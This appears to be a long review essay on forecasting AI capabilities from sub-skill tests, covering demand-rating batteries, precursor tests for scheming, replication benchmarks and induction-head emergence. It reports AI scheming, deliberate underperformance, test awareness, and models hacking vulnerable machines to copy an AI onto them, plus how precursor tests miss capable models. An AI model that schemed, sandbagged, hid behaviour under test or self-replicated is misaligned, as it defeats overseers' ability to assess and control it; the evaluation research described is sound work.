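A battery built from existing benchmarks relies on their labels, which demand ratings can check. A good test of logic should include questions that require easy, medium and hard logic (*sensitivity*) without demanding much else (*specificity*). Many of the 20 benchmarks lacked one or both of these qualities. The Civil Service Examination benchmark is labelled a test of logical reasoning but also makes considerable demands on nearly every other ability. TimeQA and two other tests of reasoning about time cover only a narrow range of difficulty, so much of a model's improvement would not show up in their scores.

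The supplement extends this to 12 benchmarks that people cite as evidence that language models can or cannot reason. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is at the low end of the reasoning scales, so a near-perfect score shows only simple reasoning. GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the graduate-level science test GPQA, is harder than the full test mainly because it demands more knowledge. Its reasoning demands are, if anything, slightly lower. An evaluator who used GPQA Diamond as the reasoning test in a battery would mostly be measuring what models know.

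Ratings can also help explain sudden changes in scores. A DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters scored 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, and 13.3% on the hard half. Most reasoning demands in the easy half are at level 3, and the hard half has more at level 4. Zhou and colleagues argue that the model's ability lies in this range, where a small increase in demand causes a large fall in success.

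That is probably only part of the explanation. With the simple curve used in the worked example, one extra level would lower 61.8% to 37%. A fall to 13.3% requires a steeper curve or increases in other demands, and several other demands did rise in the hard half.

They then apply the same idea to emergence, arguing that so-called emergent capabilities just depend on where most of a benchmark's questions lie on a model's curve. Suppose the chance of success follows a fairly steep curve, σ(2(ability − demand)), and a model's ability grows steadily from 3 to 5. If every question is at level 4, the score jumps from 12% to 88%. If the questions are spread evenly over levels 1 to 5, it rises from 50% to 87%. An evaluator who had tracked the ability with the second set could have predicted the jump on the first.

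This works if the ability itself grows smoothly. It doesn't explain why, in the experiments with different random seeds, some copies of a model acquired a capability and others of the same size did not. In such cases the ability itself may appear abruptly, and a better scale would not make the rise gradual.

### Effects of size and reasoning training

In the ability profiles, knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason at length did better at logical and quantitative reasoning, at picking out relevant information and, more surprisingly, at modelling other minds. These gains appeared even in a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. Spatial reasoning seemed to need both a large model and reasoning training.

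Larger models brought diminishing returns. In both the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model was only slightly better than the second largest on nearly every scale. The researchers consider this a real slowdown because ability levels have no upper limit, whereas benchmark scores can flatten simply because they approach 100%. However, the finding is based on nine models in two families, and models in the same family can differ in more than size.

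The comparison between reasoning models and the rest also has weaknesses. The reasoning models could write up to about 16,000 tokens per answer, while the others were limited to 2,000, so some of the advantage may come from the higher limit. The estimates for modelling other minds used only about 300 questions. If the pattern is right, reasoning training raises some abilities much more than others, and a forecast based on one overall score would miss this.

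### How general the scales are

Some of the scales overlap. Most pairs of demands in the preprint have low or moderate correlations across the battery, but the scale for learning and abstraction correlates above 0.8 with two others. Zhou and colleagues also tried predicting from fewer ratings. For the single rating in the table, they asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. The figures in the table are AUROCs.

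| Predictor uses | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| 11 broader ratings | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
| The six most informative ratings | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Atypicality, volume and guessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |

On unseen benchmarks, 11 ratings or even six do almost as well as 19. The six come from an analysis of the same battery, so their performance may be slightly overstated, and the most useful ones differed between model families. The forum post defends the finer scales because they explain more and have little downside. That is a reasonable defence for diagnosing failures, but the results give no reason to think that exactly 18 abilities exist.

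The row for overall difficulty is less favourable to the method. On unseen benchmarks, that one rating achieves about four fifths of the full set's improvement over guessing. For the six reasoning models, it averages 0.69, against 0.70 for all 19 ratings, and it does better than the full set for two of them. The full set is clearly better for the other nine models (0.77 against 0.68), and its calibration on unseen benchmarks is much better overall. But for reasoning models, which matter most now, the success in ranking new questions may come mostly from recognising hard questions, with little help from matching particular demands to particular abilities.

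The last row shows that how unusual, long and guessable a question is predicts success on familiar tasks better than its overall difficulty does, even though these features have little to do with ability.

Since a language model makes the ratings, its own weaknesses could affect them. GPT-4o might, for example, rate a question as easy because it happens to know the answer. The checks are fairly reassuring:

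- When DeepSeek-V3 rated the questions instead, the AUROCs were almost the same (0.835, 0.809 and 0.739). With a small Llama model as the rater, they fell by about 0.03 to 0.05.
- GPT-4o's ratings barely changed when the researchers shuffled the order of the answer options.
- On questions where GPT-4o's ratings differed from the human consensus, it was not noticeably more likely to get the answer wrong.

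None of these checks shows that a model uses the abilities in the rubrics. People and language models may agree that a question needs logical reasoning, but the model being tested may answer it in some other way.

The forum post states an underlying assumption that a universal set of cognitive abilities exists and that research on humans, animals and machines already covers it well. If so, more advanced systems will have no "very alien" abilities that the scales leave out. If they do have one, the ratings for a task that depends on it will cover only familiar demands, and the predictor may forecast failure where the system succeeds. Adding human abilities to the list cannot fix this form of the omitted sub-skill problem.

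Some ordinary abilities are missing too. The first version covers only text, and the forum post lists planning and carrying out plans, which are central to agents, among the abilities still to add. The profile also doesn't measure a system's tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) proposes ways to measure such tendencies and uses these measurements with ADeLe's ratings to predict risks before a model answers.

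Finally, the models in the study are at least two generations old. The newest date from the winter of 2024 to 2025, and o1 got 84% of the questions right. Few questions truly reach level 5 or above, so today's leading models would probably pass most of the battery. Their estimated abilities would then depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve beyond the hardest questions. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10, along with harder questions. Until someone applies these to current models, we don't know whether the predictions would be as accurate for them.

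### Fixed taxonomies of human cognition

Two prominent alternatives to ADeLe's scales stay closer to human psychology. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues (October 2025), gives ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory equal weight in a single score. Google DeepMind's cognitive framework (2026) also divides intelligence into abilities studied in humans and compares AI systems with people on each. Both aim to measure how close AI is to human-level intelligence, but neither tests whether its scores predict success on tasks outside its own battery.

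Such a test would be fairly simple to run, because Zhou and colleagues did something similar with two other taxonomies. Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use, sorts learning goals into six levels, from recalling facts to evaluating ideas. Miller and Tang's taxonomy sorts the uses of language models into six kinds, such as summarising and technical help. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the same questions under each taxonomy, then trained the same kind of predictor on the ratings.

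Each taxonomy reached an AUROC of only 0.66 on familiar tasks. On unseen benchmarks, Bloom's scored 0.58 and Miller and Tang's 0.56, while a single rating of difficulty scored 0.70. A sensible-looking taxonomy can therefore predict worse than one difficulty rating, although these two were never meant to predict AI performance. The frameworks from Hendrycks and DeepMind may do much better, since they cover more abilities, but there is no evidence yet for choosing either over ADeLe.

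### From measured models to future ones

All of these predictions are for models that had already taken the battery. Each predictor is trained on thousands of results from the model it predicts, and a future model has no results yet. The researchers also trained a single predictor for all 15 models, with a label identifying the model. It did about as well as the separate predictors, but a future model's label would give it no information, because none of its training data would have that label.

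Still, ADeLe has an advantage for forecasting over factor analysis, which can't detect an ability that every current model lacks. A rater can read a task that no model can do and estimate what it demands. An evaluator could therefore list a target capability's demands in advance, see which abilities current models are furthest from having, and track progress on those. The ratings may be wrong, though, and nobody can check them against results until some model starts to succeed.

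As with a measurement layout, an evaluator would also have to forecast the future model's abilities, by estimating how each ability grows with model size, computation or time and extending those trends to the new model. The evaluator would then convert the forecast abilities into a chance of success on the target task.

Errors in the forecast profile would matter a great deal. With the simple curve from the worked example, if the forecast ability is one level too high, a forecast of 50% should have been 27%, and if it is one level too low, the forecast should have been 73%. The conversion would add more error because it would have to rely on something like the formula that reached 0.757 at best, even with profiles measured from the models' own results.

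Zhou and colleagues have made a start by plotting abilities against model size for the Llama and DeepSeek families. They used these curves to describe existing models, and did not test whether curves fitted to earlier models predict the ability profiles of later ones. That test is the obvious next step, though their results suggest that such predictions could fail across model families. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model got 75% of the battery right, while Llama-3.1-405B, with more than 12 times as many parameters, got 68%. Trends fitted to the Llama models alone would have put the smaller model well behind.

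## Precursor tests for scheming that gave poor warning

AI companies already use sub-skill tests to decide when to take precautions. Their *frontier safety frameworks* are published policies that tie protective measures to what their models can do. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes the basic form as an if-then commitment. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain protections in place, and it will delay the model if necessary. Some protections, such as securing a model's files against skilled thieves, can take years to build, so a company that waits for the capability to appear may have to choose between stopping work and continuing without them. To avoid that choice, companies start preparing when a model reaches a set score on an easier test, called a precursor test.

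### Thresholds in a current framework

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without added protections could pose a risk of severe harm. The company tests how close each new leading model is to these levels. It also sets alert thresholds to identify models that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company reviews the risk and draws up a response plan.

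The faster scores rise, the wider the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level has to be. If scores on the relevant test rise by five points a month and the company does a full assessment every four months, the alert threshold needs to be at least 20 points below the critical level. If progress speeds up to ten points a month, the same gap covers only two months. The framework then allows the company to test more often or move the alert threshold. Neither would help if scores jumped from near zero to a high level between two tests.

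For *scheming*, the framework relies on sub-skills. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, defines scheming as knowingly and covertly pursuing a goal that conflicts with the developer's intentions, and treats stealth and situational awareness as prerequisites for it. A model reaches Google DeepMind's "Stealth and Situational Awareness" level, which is below its critical levels, when these abilities are good enough that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The company then regularly reassesses the risk, including the risk from using the model internally.

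The framework defines this level in words and gives no test score for it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, calls it an improvement but objects that the framework still depends on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. In October 2026, Google could not rule out that its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, was approaching this level, according to the company's safety report, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

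When a model passes a precursor test, evaluators can conclude little more than that they "could not rule out" scheming. If scheming requires situational awareness, a model without it can't scheme, but a model with it may still lack something else that scheming requires. Karnofsky uses the same logic to justify tests that are easy to run. A team can use any test if it can argue that passing is a prerequisite for the dangerous capability, and a poor result is then evidence that the model lacks that capability.

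A miss is more serious than a false alarm. A false alarm leads the company to prepare too early, which wastes time and money. A miss undermines the whole argument, because a model has done something without an ability that was supposed to be necessary for it.

### Apollo Research's back-test

Companies adopted precursor thresholds before there was much evidence that they worked. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming, published a rare check of its own earlier work in *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025). In May 2024, it designed two sets of precursor tests and based its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-4o on them. In December 2024, it published tests of scheming itself, which give a model a goal that conflicts with what its developers or users want and record whether it acts deceptively to pursue that goal. In July 2025, it compared the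 results of the precursor tests with those of the scheming tests.

One set of precursors tested self-reasoning. In one task, a model must write an email containing a particular word, which it can do only if it notices that a filter is changing its output. The other set tested theory of mind in practical situations. In one task, a user wants help with a party where their baby's sex will be a surprise. The model has to order supplies based on a doctor's email, avoid giving the sex away, and delete the messages that reveal it.

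Each task had three difficulty levels, which differed in how many hints the model received. In the easy version of the party task, the user asks the model to delete all traces of the result. In the medium version, the user says only that the model has full authority to protect the surprise. In the hard version, the user just asks for the sex to be a surprise.

Apollo Research ran every test 100 times on each of 22 models, so the standard error of a model's success rate on a single test is at most five percentage points. The kind of noise that was a problem in the chimpanzee scores therefore can't explain much of the results below.

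The precursor scores correlated at 0.82 with an independent index of general capability, but the scheming scores correlated with it at only 0.41, which was not statistically significant. If all 22 models had an index score, the 95% interval around 0.41 runs from about −0.01 to 0.71, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to fairly strong.

General capability alone accounts for about 17% of the variation in scheming scores (0.41²). A precursor battery is only worth building if it accounts for more. If the precursors were related to scheming only through general capability, they would correlate with scheming scores at 0.82 × 0.41, or 0.34, and account for about 11% of the variation.

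Apollo Research did not publish a single summary figure for comparison, but it describes the *R*² values as low, both within each difficulty level and across levels. The easy precursors were somewhat useful for predicting the easy scheming tests, while the hard precursors were neutral or misleading. Even this assessment is generous, because an evaluator making a real forecast would not know in advance which part of the target was predictable.

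A safety framework needs a threshold more than a correlation, so Apollo Research also searched for a threshold. To illustrate the search with invented scores, an evaluator might set the precursor threshold at 0.3 and want a warning about any model that scores above 0.1 on the target.

| Model | Precursor score | Target score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.00 | Correctly gives no warning |
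| B | 0.20 | 0.30 | Miss |
| C | 0.40 | 0.05 | False alarm |
| D | 0.60 | 0.50 | Correct warning |

The evaluator can remove the miss by raising the target threshold to 0.4, but then a model can become fairly good at the target without setting off a warning. Lowering the precursor threshold to 0.15 also removes the miss, but the evaluator knows this only after seeing Model B's results. In a larger sample, a lower precursor threshold would usually cause more false alarms.

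Apollo Research tried 100 pairs of thresholds at each difficulty level. Some pairs produced few misses, but often for trivial reasons. For example, one pair counted a model as a miss only if it scored above 0.85 on scheming, when a warning would be of little use. Many of the more demanding pairs, with the precursor threshold at least as high as the scheming threshold, produced misses. Apollo Research considers the error rates unacceptable for high-risk decisions. The negative result is more convincing because searching so many pairs with only 22 models could easily have turned up a threshold that looked good by chance.

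If the precursors come before scheming, models should also score higher on them than on scheming tests of the same difficulty. They mostly did at the easy and medium levels, but not at the hard level. The easy and medium results mean little, because any test will come first if it is easy enough. For example, a test that every model passes would come before scheming but would give a permanent false alarm.

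"Early" here means that a model passes the precursor at a lower level of ability than it needs to pass the target. None of these checks measures lead time in months, because all 22 models already existed and took both sets of tests.

### Why the precursors predicted so little

Many models scored zero on the hard versions of both the precursor and scheming tests. Identical scores leave nothing to correlate, as with an ability that every model lacks. This is a reason to doubt the tests, but it isn't evidence for or against shared components.

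Apollo Research attributes the zeros on the precursor tests to the hard tasks usually requiring one unexpected insight. In the email task, models had to check whether something was altering their output. Models rarely have reason to suspect this, so even very capable ones often didn't check, and failed. A model could therefore reason well about its own situation and still score zero. If scheming doesn't require the same insight, that model may later pass the scheming tests, and the precursor tests will have given no warning.

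This explanation fits the better results at the easy level, where hints supply the insight. But the easy scheming tests also come with strong hints, so their agreement with the precursor tests may partly reflect how well models act on detailed instructions. Apollo Research's results can't separate these explanations.

Capability also differs from *propensity*, which is how likely a system is to use a capability when it has the chance. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, for example by obediently helping a criminal, or misaligned without being dangerous. Apollo Research acknowledges that its scheming tests measure a mix of capability and propensity.

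Suppose two models would each succeed at a scheming task in 80% of the runs in which they tried, but one tries in half of its runs and the other in a tenth. They would score 0.40 and 0.08 despite having the same capability. No sub-skill test, however good, could predict that difference. If scheming scores depend on both capability and how often a model tries, that would also explain why they tracked general capability less closely than precursor scores did.

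The target test depends on a model's propensity to scheme as well as its ability, which explains false alarms much better than misses. A model that can scheme but doesn't will pass the precursors and fail the target, producing a false alarm. In a miss, the model fails the precursors but scores well on the target. That score shows it is capable, so it should have passed the precursors too if they measured necessary abilities.

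Some of the misses could still come from propensity, if propensity affects scores on the precursor tests. In the hard version of the party task, a model has to delete somebody's emails without being told that it may. A cautious model might understand who knows what and still leave the emails alone, so its theory-of-mind score would be too low. Apollo Research doesn't raise this possibility. Asking the model afterwards which emails would spoil the surprise would be a fairly easy way to test it.

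The suite was also small, and Apollo Research calls its analysis less rigorous than a published paper and warns against broad conclusions.

All of these explanations point to faults in the tests, so they give little reason to doubt the shared-component view. The misses would count against that view if they persisted after the tests were fixed. The precursor tasks would need to produce a range of scores instead of mostly zeros, several different tasks would need to give similar estimates of each model's self-reasoning, and the target would need to measure capability alone. If models with poor self-reasoning still passed the target, self-reasoning would not be a necessary component of it. Very different target scores among models with equal sub-skill scores would favour the branching view, unless the battery had left out a sub-skill.

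This distinction is of little help to a company with a safety framework, because the company can't act on the components of scheming until somebody can measure them. Apollo Research specialises in tests for scheming and designed these precursors to predict it, but they still gave poor warning.

### Measuring the target directly

Apollo Research recommends trying to build a test of the dangerous capability itself before building a precursor test. But a direct test may show nothing until a model already has the capability. If protections take a year to prepare, a company that starts preparing only then will go a year without them.

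Karnofsky proposes combining cheap prerequisite tests with a *limit eval* for each dangerous capability, meaning the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For weapons, this eval might test whether a model can guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. Limit evals are expensive, so evaluators would run them when models start passing the prerequisite tests. He expects easy tests to become less informative as models improve, because passing one is neither reassuring nor a clear sign of danger.

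It is sensible to skip a direct test when a model fails a precursor that takes less effort to run, as long as that failure rules out the capability. Apollo Research's results include models that failed a hard precursor but could pass the direct test, so an evaluator following this rule would have missed them. Direct testing gives no advance warning, but a precursor that misses capable models may be worse, since it gives false reassurance.

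An easier version of the target might be a better precursor than a separate sub-skill. When Apollo Research compared the easy and medium versions of its scheming tests, the easy version had the higher score in 55% of cases and the medium version in 8%, with the rest tied. Evaluators could therefore treat success with hints as a sign that later models may succeed without them. However, the hints push the model towards its goal as well as making the task easier, so they probably raise its propensity to scheme along with its chance of success.

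Direct tests can address propensity more explicitly. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes tests of three Gemini 3 models under different conditions. In some conditions, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal or encouraged it to act more independently. A model that succeeds only when given the goal has the capability but has shown no propensity. Google DeepMind's framework uses the same distinction. A model that has reached the Stealth and Situational Awareness level can still count as an acceptable risk if the company judges it very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

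That judgement depends on the model behaving normally during tests. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, covers models released up to October 2025. It found that models can deliberately underperform when told to. The institute also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no case of a model reasoning openly about underperforming unprompted. In a few cases, models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. Mowshowitz reports that Gemini 4 Argon shows much more of this test awareness than earlier Gemini models, and that the effect on the results is unclear. Test awareness could distort both direct tests and precursors, but it is a bigger problem for a direct test of scheming, because a scheming model would have reason to behave well in it.

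### RepliBench and the steps of a task

Self-reasoning and theory of mind are general abilities that might contribute to many capabilities. The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) instead divides one capability, autonomous replication, into its steps. In autonomous replication, an AI system makes copies of itself that can spread across the internet. To identify these steps, the institute adapted *fault tree analysis*, an engineering method that starts from an unwanted outcome and works backwards through everything that has to happen first.

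To copy itself and keep the copy running, a model would need to obtain its own weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model), obtain money or computing power, set up the copy on a new machine, and prevent humans from regaining control. Twenty families of tasks test parts of these four capabilities, mostly in simulated settings.

The steps are easier to defend as necessary than general abilities are. A copy obviously can't run without a computer, but it is debatable whether a system must be good at theory of mind to scheme. However, a battery of steps for replication gives little help with forecasting other capabilities, such as persuasion, so it lacks the main attraction of generic sub-skills, which is that the same tests could help forecast many capabilities.

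The institute tested seven leading models. The best model had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest form of nine. This standard is lenient because, if attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7% of the time has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten. That suits a test designed to show what models can't do, but a model with a 7% success rate on each step would very rarely complete every step in a row.

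The institute later reported that success on 11 of the 20 evaluations rose from under 5% for the best model of early 2023 to over 60% for two models by summer 2025. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at setting up copies and keeping them running. A model needs all four capabilities, so an evaluator who tracked each one could anticipate a sharp rise.

That forecast assumes that success on the individual tasks predicts success at replication, which RepliBench does not establish. The institute says that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate, but it doesn't claim that a model that can do them all will succeed. The tasks are simplified, and in a real attempt the model would have to complete them in sequence without being detected. The institute listed tests of the complete process as future work.

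Palisade Research, a US group, has since tested something closer to full self-replication (Min, 2026, *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*). It instructed models to break into deliberately vulnerable computers and start a working copy of an AI model there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. Both installed a version of Qwen because they have no access to their own weights. Size was a poor guide to success among the Qwen models, which copied themselves. A newer one with 27 billion parameters succeeded in 33% of attempts and an older one with 122 billion in 19%.

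On the same test, Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, had succeeded only about 5% of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. Each attempt involved roughly five steps. If the steps were independent and equally difficult, a rise from 5% to 81% overall would require each step's success rate to rise only from 55% to 96%. Tests of the separate steps could then have given a clear signal while the overall score was still very low. These per-step rates are calculated from the overall scores because the published results don't include measured ones.

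Palisade Research didn't compare its results with RepliBench scores, so they don't show whether RepliBench predicted anything. Scores on both tests rose, but this is weak evidence of a link because scores on almost every AI test rose over the same period. The results also don't show whether models tend to replicate without being told to, since these models were following instructions. The AI Security Institute had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously when it published its trends report.

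The two tests also involve different routes to replication. In RepliBench, every model failed a simulated bank-style identity check, and the institute concluded that models would struggle to use ordinary financial services without human help. In Palisade Research's test, the models took over other people's machines, so they did not need to pay for any. An evaluator who relied on the failed identity check would have been reassured about replication on rented computers but would have learned nothing about replication on stolen ones. A step that is necessary on one route may be avoidable on another, and if a model finds the other route, the test will appear to have missed the capability.

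## Early signs and diverging outcomes in small models trained from scratch

A company usually trains each leading model once, so a precursor test can be checked against only one training run per model. Researchers can train a small model hundreds of times, varying only the random seed or removing the data that a capability depends on, and can save the model often enough to see what appeared first. Small models are therefore good for testing the shared-component and branching views, although the capabilities involved are far simpler than scheming or self-replication.

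### Induction and its precursor

*Induction* means continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text. Suppose a story mentions Ottoline Varga once, and "Ottoline" appears again two pages later. A model capable of induction will predict "Varga" next, even if that name never occurred in its training data.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traces this ability to a pair of *attention heads*, the parts of a language model that bring in information from earlier words. The *previous-token head* labels each word with the word before it, so "Varga" gets the label "Ottoline". The *induction head*, in a later layer, finds a word whose label matches the current word and copies that word, so when "Ottoline" comes up again, it copies "Varga".

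The induction head searches labels supplied by the previous-token head, so the previous-token head is part of the ability as well as a precursor to it. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly early in training, just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When Olsson and colleagues disabled these heads in small models, much of that improvement disappeared. Their evidence for large models is mostly correlational.

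The timing depends largely on the training set-up. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of training steps before induction heads form is about

574,000 / (*B*⁰·³⁷ × *C*⁰·⁶²)

where *B* is the number of passages the model reads at each step and *C* is the length of each passage in tokens. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps. With 32 passages it gives about 2,200, though the model will have read 55% more text by then. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters.

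The predicted and observed times, measured in tokens read, have a correlation of 0.986. Part of that agreement is automatic, because *B* and *C* are used in both the prediction and the token count. Still, anyone can make this forecast before training starts, without a battery. However, it predicts the same time for every run with the same settings.

### Forecasting individual runs

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Gunner Levi Howe tested whether the precursor could tell such runs apart. Howe trained 30 two-layer models, differing only in random seed, on an artificial language in which each token depends only on the one before it, except where a passage repeats earlier material. Howe counted induction as having emerged when repetition improved a model's predictions by 2 nats, meaning the model gave the right token about seven times as much probability. The warning sign was an early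 rise in the previous-token score, which measures how strongly a first-layer head attends to the preceding token.

All 30 models acquired induction, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came before induction in every model, by a median of 975 steps, or about 15% of the training. The rank correlation between alarm times and emergence times was 0.977 (95% interval 0.911 to 0.995).

A high correlation doesn't guarantee a useful warning. Howe also tried an alarm based on training loss (the model's average prediction error), choosing the threshold afterwards to make the alarm look as good as possible. It ranked the runs equally well, but its median lead was 50 steps and in the worst case it came 25 steps after the event, so it was mostly detecting the jump as it happened.

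The models' partial success at copying also rose slightly before the jump, but this did not predict when the jump would come (rank correlation −0.03). That counts against relying only on behavioural tests, which make up most of the batteries evaluators use. Partial copying is an early form of the target itself, so a separate behavioural sub-skill might have predicted the timing better. One reason to doubt this is that, in this language, the current token is enough to predict the next one except in repeated passages. The previous-token head is therefore useful only for copying, and a component like this can be in place before it improves anything a behavioural test would measure.

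From half of the runs, Howe derived a rule that induction should emerge between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. The rule held for all the other runs. Howe then publicly committed to the rule and tested it on new set-ups. These tests also included models that could not form induction because the training text had no repetition or the model had only one layer. The last row of the table uses a later version of the rule.

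| Test | Emerged within the forecast interval | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Same set-up, new seeds | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 blocked runs |
| Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New language of the same kind | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New learning rate, later version | 5 of 5 | None |

These are strong results for a forecast of a sudden event, but the problem was fairly easy. A single guess of 6,525 steps for all of the original 30 runs would have been off by at most 875 steps. The precursor narrows the window from 1,750 steps to 300, but only after roughly 85% of the wait has passed. A forecaster would want to use the formula from Aoyama and colleagues for an early estimate and the precursor for a more exact one later.

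The fixed delay was also less general than it had seemed in the blind tests. Halving either the learning rate (how much the model changes at each step) or the batch size made the gap between alarm and emergence about 2.3 times as long. In a retrospective look at 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm consistently came about 84% of the way to emergence. The later version of the rule therefore predicts emergence at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time.

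The proportional rule passed its own blind test but is much less precise than the fixed rule. After an alarm at step 5,500, it gives an interval of 1,375 steps, compared with 300 for the fixed rule. That is not much narrower than the range of the original 30 runs. An evaluator who changes the training method must either accept this less precise forecast or train a new set of models to recalibrate the delay. Nobody knows why the figure is about 84%, or whether it would be the same for another capability.

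### A component with more than one use

The blocked runs in these tests never developed a previous-token head, because it would not have helped them. Howe therefore designed a "trap" language in which the next token also depends on the token before the current one. In this language, a model needs a previous-token head to predict even ordinary text, whether or not it can learn induction.

In this language, the precursor alone raised a false alarm on all ten blocked runs. Partial success at copying, used alone, also briefly raised a false alarm in two of the ten runs that acquired induction. When Howe required both signals at the same time, there were no false alarms. The combined signal also put the ten successful runs in exactly the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

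This complicates the case against behavioural tests. A combined alarm goes off only once both of its signals have arrived, so the later signal sets the timing. If the previous-token head forms early in the trap language, as it did in the blocked runs, the later signal was probably the behavioural one. Behaviour may therefore have supplied most of the timing information in the trap language, even though it supplied none in another language.

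The trap language also shows a drawback of testing *generic* sub-skills. Many capabilities need them, so a few tests can serve many forecasts. But the more uses a sub-skill has, the more likely a model is to develop it without acquiring the particular capability the evaluator is worried about. Apollo Research's tests of self-reasoning and theory of mind may have had this problem, because a model needs both abilities for many things besides scheming.

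Howe found related problems in 466 earlier runs on *grokking*, in which a small model first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. In one set of arithmetic runs, no method could keep false alarms to 5%, because runs that would never learn the rule showed more signs of progress than runs that would. On images of handwritten digits, the forecaster that best avoided false alarms warned a median of 10,400 steps ahead, but it failed when the training method changed. A simpler probe of what the model had learned still worked after the change, but it was more prone to false alarms elsewhere.

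In public language models trained on real text, the previous-token head also came before induction. The version of OLMo-2 saved after 1 billion tokens had the head but could not yet continue repeated sequences, while the version saved after 21 billion tokens could. Such models can't show whether individual runs are predictable, because each set-up normally has only one run. All five Pythia model suites that Howe examined acquired induction at about the same point, as the formula based on batch and passage size implies. The smallest one later lost much of it, so a capability that emerges as forecast may not last.

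All of Howe's forecasts concern a single named capability with a known mechanism, and the runs used for timing trained two-layer models on artificial languages. For most capabilities that worry evaluators, nobody has identified anything like the previous-token head. A company would also need several runs to calibrate the delay and some blocked runs to measure false alarms. Howe had no false alarms in 33 blocked runs when using the appropriate signal for each language, but even that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

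### Runs that end in different places

All of Howe's unblocked models learned induction, so the only question was when they learned it. Zhao and colleagues tested partly retrained language models on exam questions and found some evidence that otherwise identical runs can end up with different capabilities. They also trained small models from scratch, using 200 seeds per model size on an addition task and 250 on a counting task.

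In the addition task, the models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. In the counting task, they were trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and had to produce sequences of 60. Scores at the training lengths don't show which models have learned a method that works at longer lengths. For instance, counting models with only one layer were nearly perfect at the training lengths, but all of them failed at 60.

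None of the smallest models could add the longer numbers. Once models had at least three layers, or at least two attention heads per layer, some seeds produced models that did well and others produced models that did badly, with few in between. The split remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error. As models grew beyond that minimum size, the share of successful runs and the average score of those runs both rose gradually.

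An average over runs hides this. In the invented example below, successful runs score 90%, failed runs score zero, and larger models succeed more often.

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| 3 | 40% | 36% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| 5 | 70% | 63% | 90% |
| 6 | 90% | 81% | 90% |

No run ever scores 54%, but the average makes it look as if every model improves steadily. One run in ten has the capability at size 1, though someone looking only at the most common score might conclude that it needs a model of size 4. A company that trains one model of each size can't count on seeing either pattern. It has an 18% chance (0.6 × 0.3) that its size 4 model succeeds and its size 5 model fails, and it might then look for some other explanation when the difference is due only to luck.

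The share of successful runs doesn't always rise with model size. In the counting task, it fell over a range of widths and then recovered, which gave the average score a U shape even though the successful runs kept improving throughout. An evaluator looking only at the average would have missed that improvement and concluded that wider models were getting worse at counting.

Another task comes closer to the situation the branching view describes, in which systems match on the available tests and then diverge. Small language models learned to turn statements into questions. The correct rule is to move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so "The dog that can't swim will bark" becomes "Will the dog that can't swim bark?" A model that has learned to move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence will instead produce "Can't the dog that swim will bark?" The practice questions used only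 sentences for which both rules give the same answer, so models following either rule score about 100% on familiar sentences. On sentences for which the rules give different answers, models following the correct rule score about 100% and models following the other score about 0%.

Zhao and colleagues varied how much the rest of the training text favoured the correct rule, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When 10% of the practice statements had the helpful structure, some runs scored zero on the new sentences and others scored 80 to 100%. With 90% helpful statements, three-layer models clustered around 70%. Six-layer models applied a rule more consistently, but it was sometimes the wrong one, so most scored 100% and some scored zero.

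Scores on familiar sentences would not have predicted which six-layer models would fail, though a broader set of grammar tests might have distinguished the runs. Average training error looks like an unpromising substitute, at least in the exam experiment, where it varied smoothly across seeds while exam results fell into separate groups.

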